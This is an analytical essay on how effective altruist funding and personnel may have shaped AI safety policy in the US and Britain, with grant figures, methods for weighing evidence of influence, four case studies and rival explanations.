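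Credibility is the most doubtful of the five for AI safety. The House Science Committee complained in 2023 that much of the research lacked rigour. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers. None cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, although nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties. One person coded all ten, so this is only weak evidence of how common the problem is.

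Taillandier and colleagues explain why the donors took up AI. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, concluded in the mid-2010s that no existing field had expertise on the dangers of advanced AI. If so, outsiders could reasonably start one. When governments wanted specialists in 2023, many of those available had come through this new field. The AI part of the study draws on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, plus 15 later ones on AI safety. It is good evidence of the donors' reasons, but not of why ministers acted as they did.

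*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach traces how they presented some kinds of regulation as infeasible or even un-American. Hearings don't show which of the arguments made in public persuaded senators.

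*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than universities, civil society groups and government bodies did. This counts against the theory that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material, at least through public comments alone. However, the study does not separate effective altruist groups from other civil society groups, and it would miss any drafts a think tank sent straight to the White House.

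### The money

The available figures for effective altruist funding divide it by cause and do not separate policy work from research. Adding up the grants that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures recorded for three American organisations gives a partial series.

| Year of grant | CSET | RAND | Horizon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $55.0m | – | – | $55.0m |
| 2021 | $46.9m | – | – | $46.9m |
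| 2022–23 | – | $16.0m | $14.7m | $30.7m |
| 2024–25 | – | $26.0m | Not known | $26.0m |

The grants total about $159 million over seven years, or about $23 million a year. This is a minimum, because tax filings suggest that RAND received about $10 million more, and the table leaves out British and UN groups, campaigners and other donors. Each grant is listed under the year it was awarded, but some paid for several years of work, so the fall in awards after 2019 does not mean that spending fell.

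William Thibeau of the conservative Claremont Institute brought a far larger figure into the political argument when he wrote in Compact that six aligned grantmakers had deployed $1.25 billion in 2025. He does not name the six or explain what the total includes, but it is plausible. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion that year, and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts GiveWell's grants at $418 million. Together these exceed $1.4 billion, but some of the money is counted twice because Coefficient Giving helps fund GiveWell's recommendations. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) estimated about $1.2 billion for 2024, from a wider group of funders.

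Much of the $1.25 billion pays for things like malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so it is a very poor measure of political spending. The trend is also uncertain. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) at first reported a steady decline since 2022, but Jacco withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied missing data. One reader thought Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Another pointed out that being "an EA funder" is a matter of degree, since many donors support the same charities without belonging to the movement.

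The sums in the table cannot be compared exactly with industry lobbying, because American companies report their federal lobbying spending as a single total and list the subjects without dividing the money among them. Microsoft's total, for example, covers tax and immigration as well as AI. The nearest comparison is with election money. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, nearly four-fifths of what the three organisations in the table received in seven years. Anthropic's $40 million gift to the other side is larger than anything in the table except the grants to CSET. But campaign advertisements and research fellowships work so differently that the ratio is weak evidence of which had more influence.

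Governments have also overtaken philanthropy as the main source of money for AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* dates the change to around 2023, as Britain, Canada, the European Union and others began to pay for research. Open Philanthropy sometimes works with governments. In 2024 it joined Britain's technology department, which runs the AI Security Institute, in a £5 million programme to study better ways of doing research.

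### How to test a claim of influence

Four kinds of evidence help to show whether a group changed a particular decision.

Timing can rule out a claim that the movement caused a policy, but it seldom proves one. To influence a policy, a proposal has to reach officials before they settle the text, which may be weeks or months before they publish it.

Shared wording is stronger evidence of influence when it is unusual. Two documents that both ask for safety testing may be unrelated, but two that contain the same odd number or the same mistake are probably connected. Tran and colleagues cite the scholar Carpenter's warning that a rule can suit a group without the group having captured the regulator. They also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Officials may include even a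 formal citation only to protect the rule in court.

The best testimony comes from the people who made the decision, but most of them have a reason to exaggerate or play down an outsider's part, so it is stronger when drafts or emails support it. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington said that warnings about existential risk were "constantly in your face", and asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding. The remark deserves some weight because the researcher had little to gain from it, but it describes the atmosphere in Washington and not the origin of any rule.

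The hardest part of measuring the movement's influence is estimating what would have happened without it. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, a researcher who wins a grant to study a problem that ten other teams are also studying. If one of them would have found the same result, her grant achieved much less than her published work suggests. Effective altruists have a similar disagreement about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it sped up a dangerous technology, and defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. In policy, an outside group may bring a decision forward by a year or two. Its influence is then the value of having the policy for that extra time, not the value of the whole policy.

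A made-up example shows how much the strength of the evidence matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a think tank shaped a clause in a law, then finds that the clause resembles the think tank's paper. Such a match would occur 80 per cent of the time if the think tank had shaped the clause and, because the idea was popular, 40 per cent of the time if it had not. The odds of influence are then 80 to 40, or a 67 per cent chance. If the clause also shared a detail with the paper so unusual that the whole match would occur only 4 per cent of the time without the think tank's influence, the odds would be 80 to 4, or a 95 per cent chance.

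### Four decisions

The testimony and the timing suggest that former CSET staff shaped the chip controls of October 2022, though the wording of the controls only partly matches CSET's papers. The Washington Examiner points out that national security hawks also tend to favour such controls, so a hawkish official with no link to CSET could have reached the same policy. The former CSET staff had a large influence on the rules, but longtermism probably had very little effect on them.

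The best evidence of influence on the 2023 executive order is RAND's admission that it made initial recommendations. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* adds a little evidence from the order's wording, which was specific on only a few subjects, including biosecurity. RAND was studying at the time whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon, so the wording fits its involvement, although CSIS also found that governments generally shared the concern. RAND very likely influenced the details of the reporting rule, but probably not the decision to have one.

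British resilience planning is the best-documented case, because the Cabinet Office promised the All-Party Group by email that it would review its risk assessment. The main doubt is whether officials would have done so anyway. In late 2020, with Covid-19 spreading, any competent government would have wanted such a review, though the group may well have brought it forward or improved it.

The movement's influence is hardest to judge in the case of the AI Security Institute. In March 2023, the government's white paper treated existential risk from AI as high in impact but low in probability, yet within six months Rishi Sunak was using the phrase in speeches. Effective altruists had contact with officials during those months. TIME reported that Jess Whittlestone of CLTR was spending much of her time advising British officials on AI policy. But in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government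 thanks business leaders, civil society and academics for views that helped to shape the discussions. In *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), the campaign group The Citizens accused the taskforce of having both conflicts of interest with big technology companies and several adherents of effective altruism. If both charges are true, a list of names cannot show which group had more influence. Emails from Downing Street in May and June 2023 would be much better evidence. Without them, the movement's influence is easier to see in what the institute studied than in the decision to hold a summit.

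### Rival causes

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each of the main rival causes contributed.

| Rival cause | Chip controls | 2023 executive order | British resilience | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Little | Little | Main cause | Little |
| Rivalry with China | Main cause | Some | Little | Little |
| ChatGPT | None | Main cause | None by 2022 | Main cause |
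| Scientists' warnings | Little | Strong | Some | Strong |
| Company lobbying | Little | Some | Little | Strong |

No single rival explanation accounts for all four decisions. ChatGPT came out 54 days after the chip controls, so it cannot have caused them, and Covid-19 does little to explain why a government would test language models. Britain also had its own reason to lead on AI safety. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) called the summit something of a coup for Sunak, since few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected other countries to follow Britain's lead.

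The scientists' warnings were partly connected to the movement. Campos and Schiff credit the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction with amplifying concern about AI in 2023. A group with grants from Open Philanthropy organised the statement. But Hinton's views carried weight because of his own research, and the grants don't explain why hundreds of scientists signed. The movement probably deserves some credit for getting the warnings heard, but not for how many scientists were worried.

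People with ties to the movement were involved in all four cases, whereas each rival cause is strong in only some of them. This is weaker evidence of the movement's influence than it looks, since the cases are well known partly because journalists and critics found those people there. A fair estimate also has to count the times when the movement tried and failed.

### Efforts that produced little

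The failures include most of the pandemic money sought in Washington, the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill in London, the UN envoy, and crowd forecasts that intelligence analysts rarely cited. These failures matter for judging the successes, because when a network promotes dozens of proposals, a few will be adopted by coincidence.

*The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) concluded that the open letter of March 2023 made headlines but did nothing to slow the development of AI. The letter did fail in its stated aim, since no major company stopped training, but it also drew the attention of European legislators then working on the AI Act.

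Some failures have a more ordinary cause. A government adviser who has briefed ministers and senior officials for ten years has complained on the movement's forum that its research is often no use for this work. A brief needs a specific decision that the government has the power to take, with a cost, a date and a few recommendations that an official can copy into a document. The adviser has no time to turn a theoretical paper into a brief. If an outside group supplies usable text and an effective altruist group only a general argument, the adviser will use the outside group's text, despite sympathising with the movement. They would also hesitate to show a minister work from a body with a name like the Future of Humanity Institute.

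This is one person's experience in an unnamed country, and usable advice can still fail, as several specific proposals in *Future Proof* did. But the complaint fits the American successes well, because Saif Khan's papers and the drafts RAND reportedly wrote gave officials something specific to work from.
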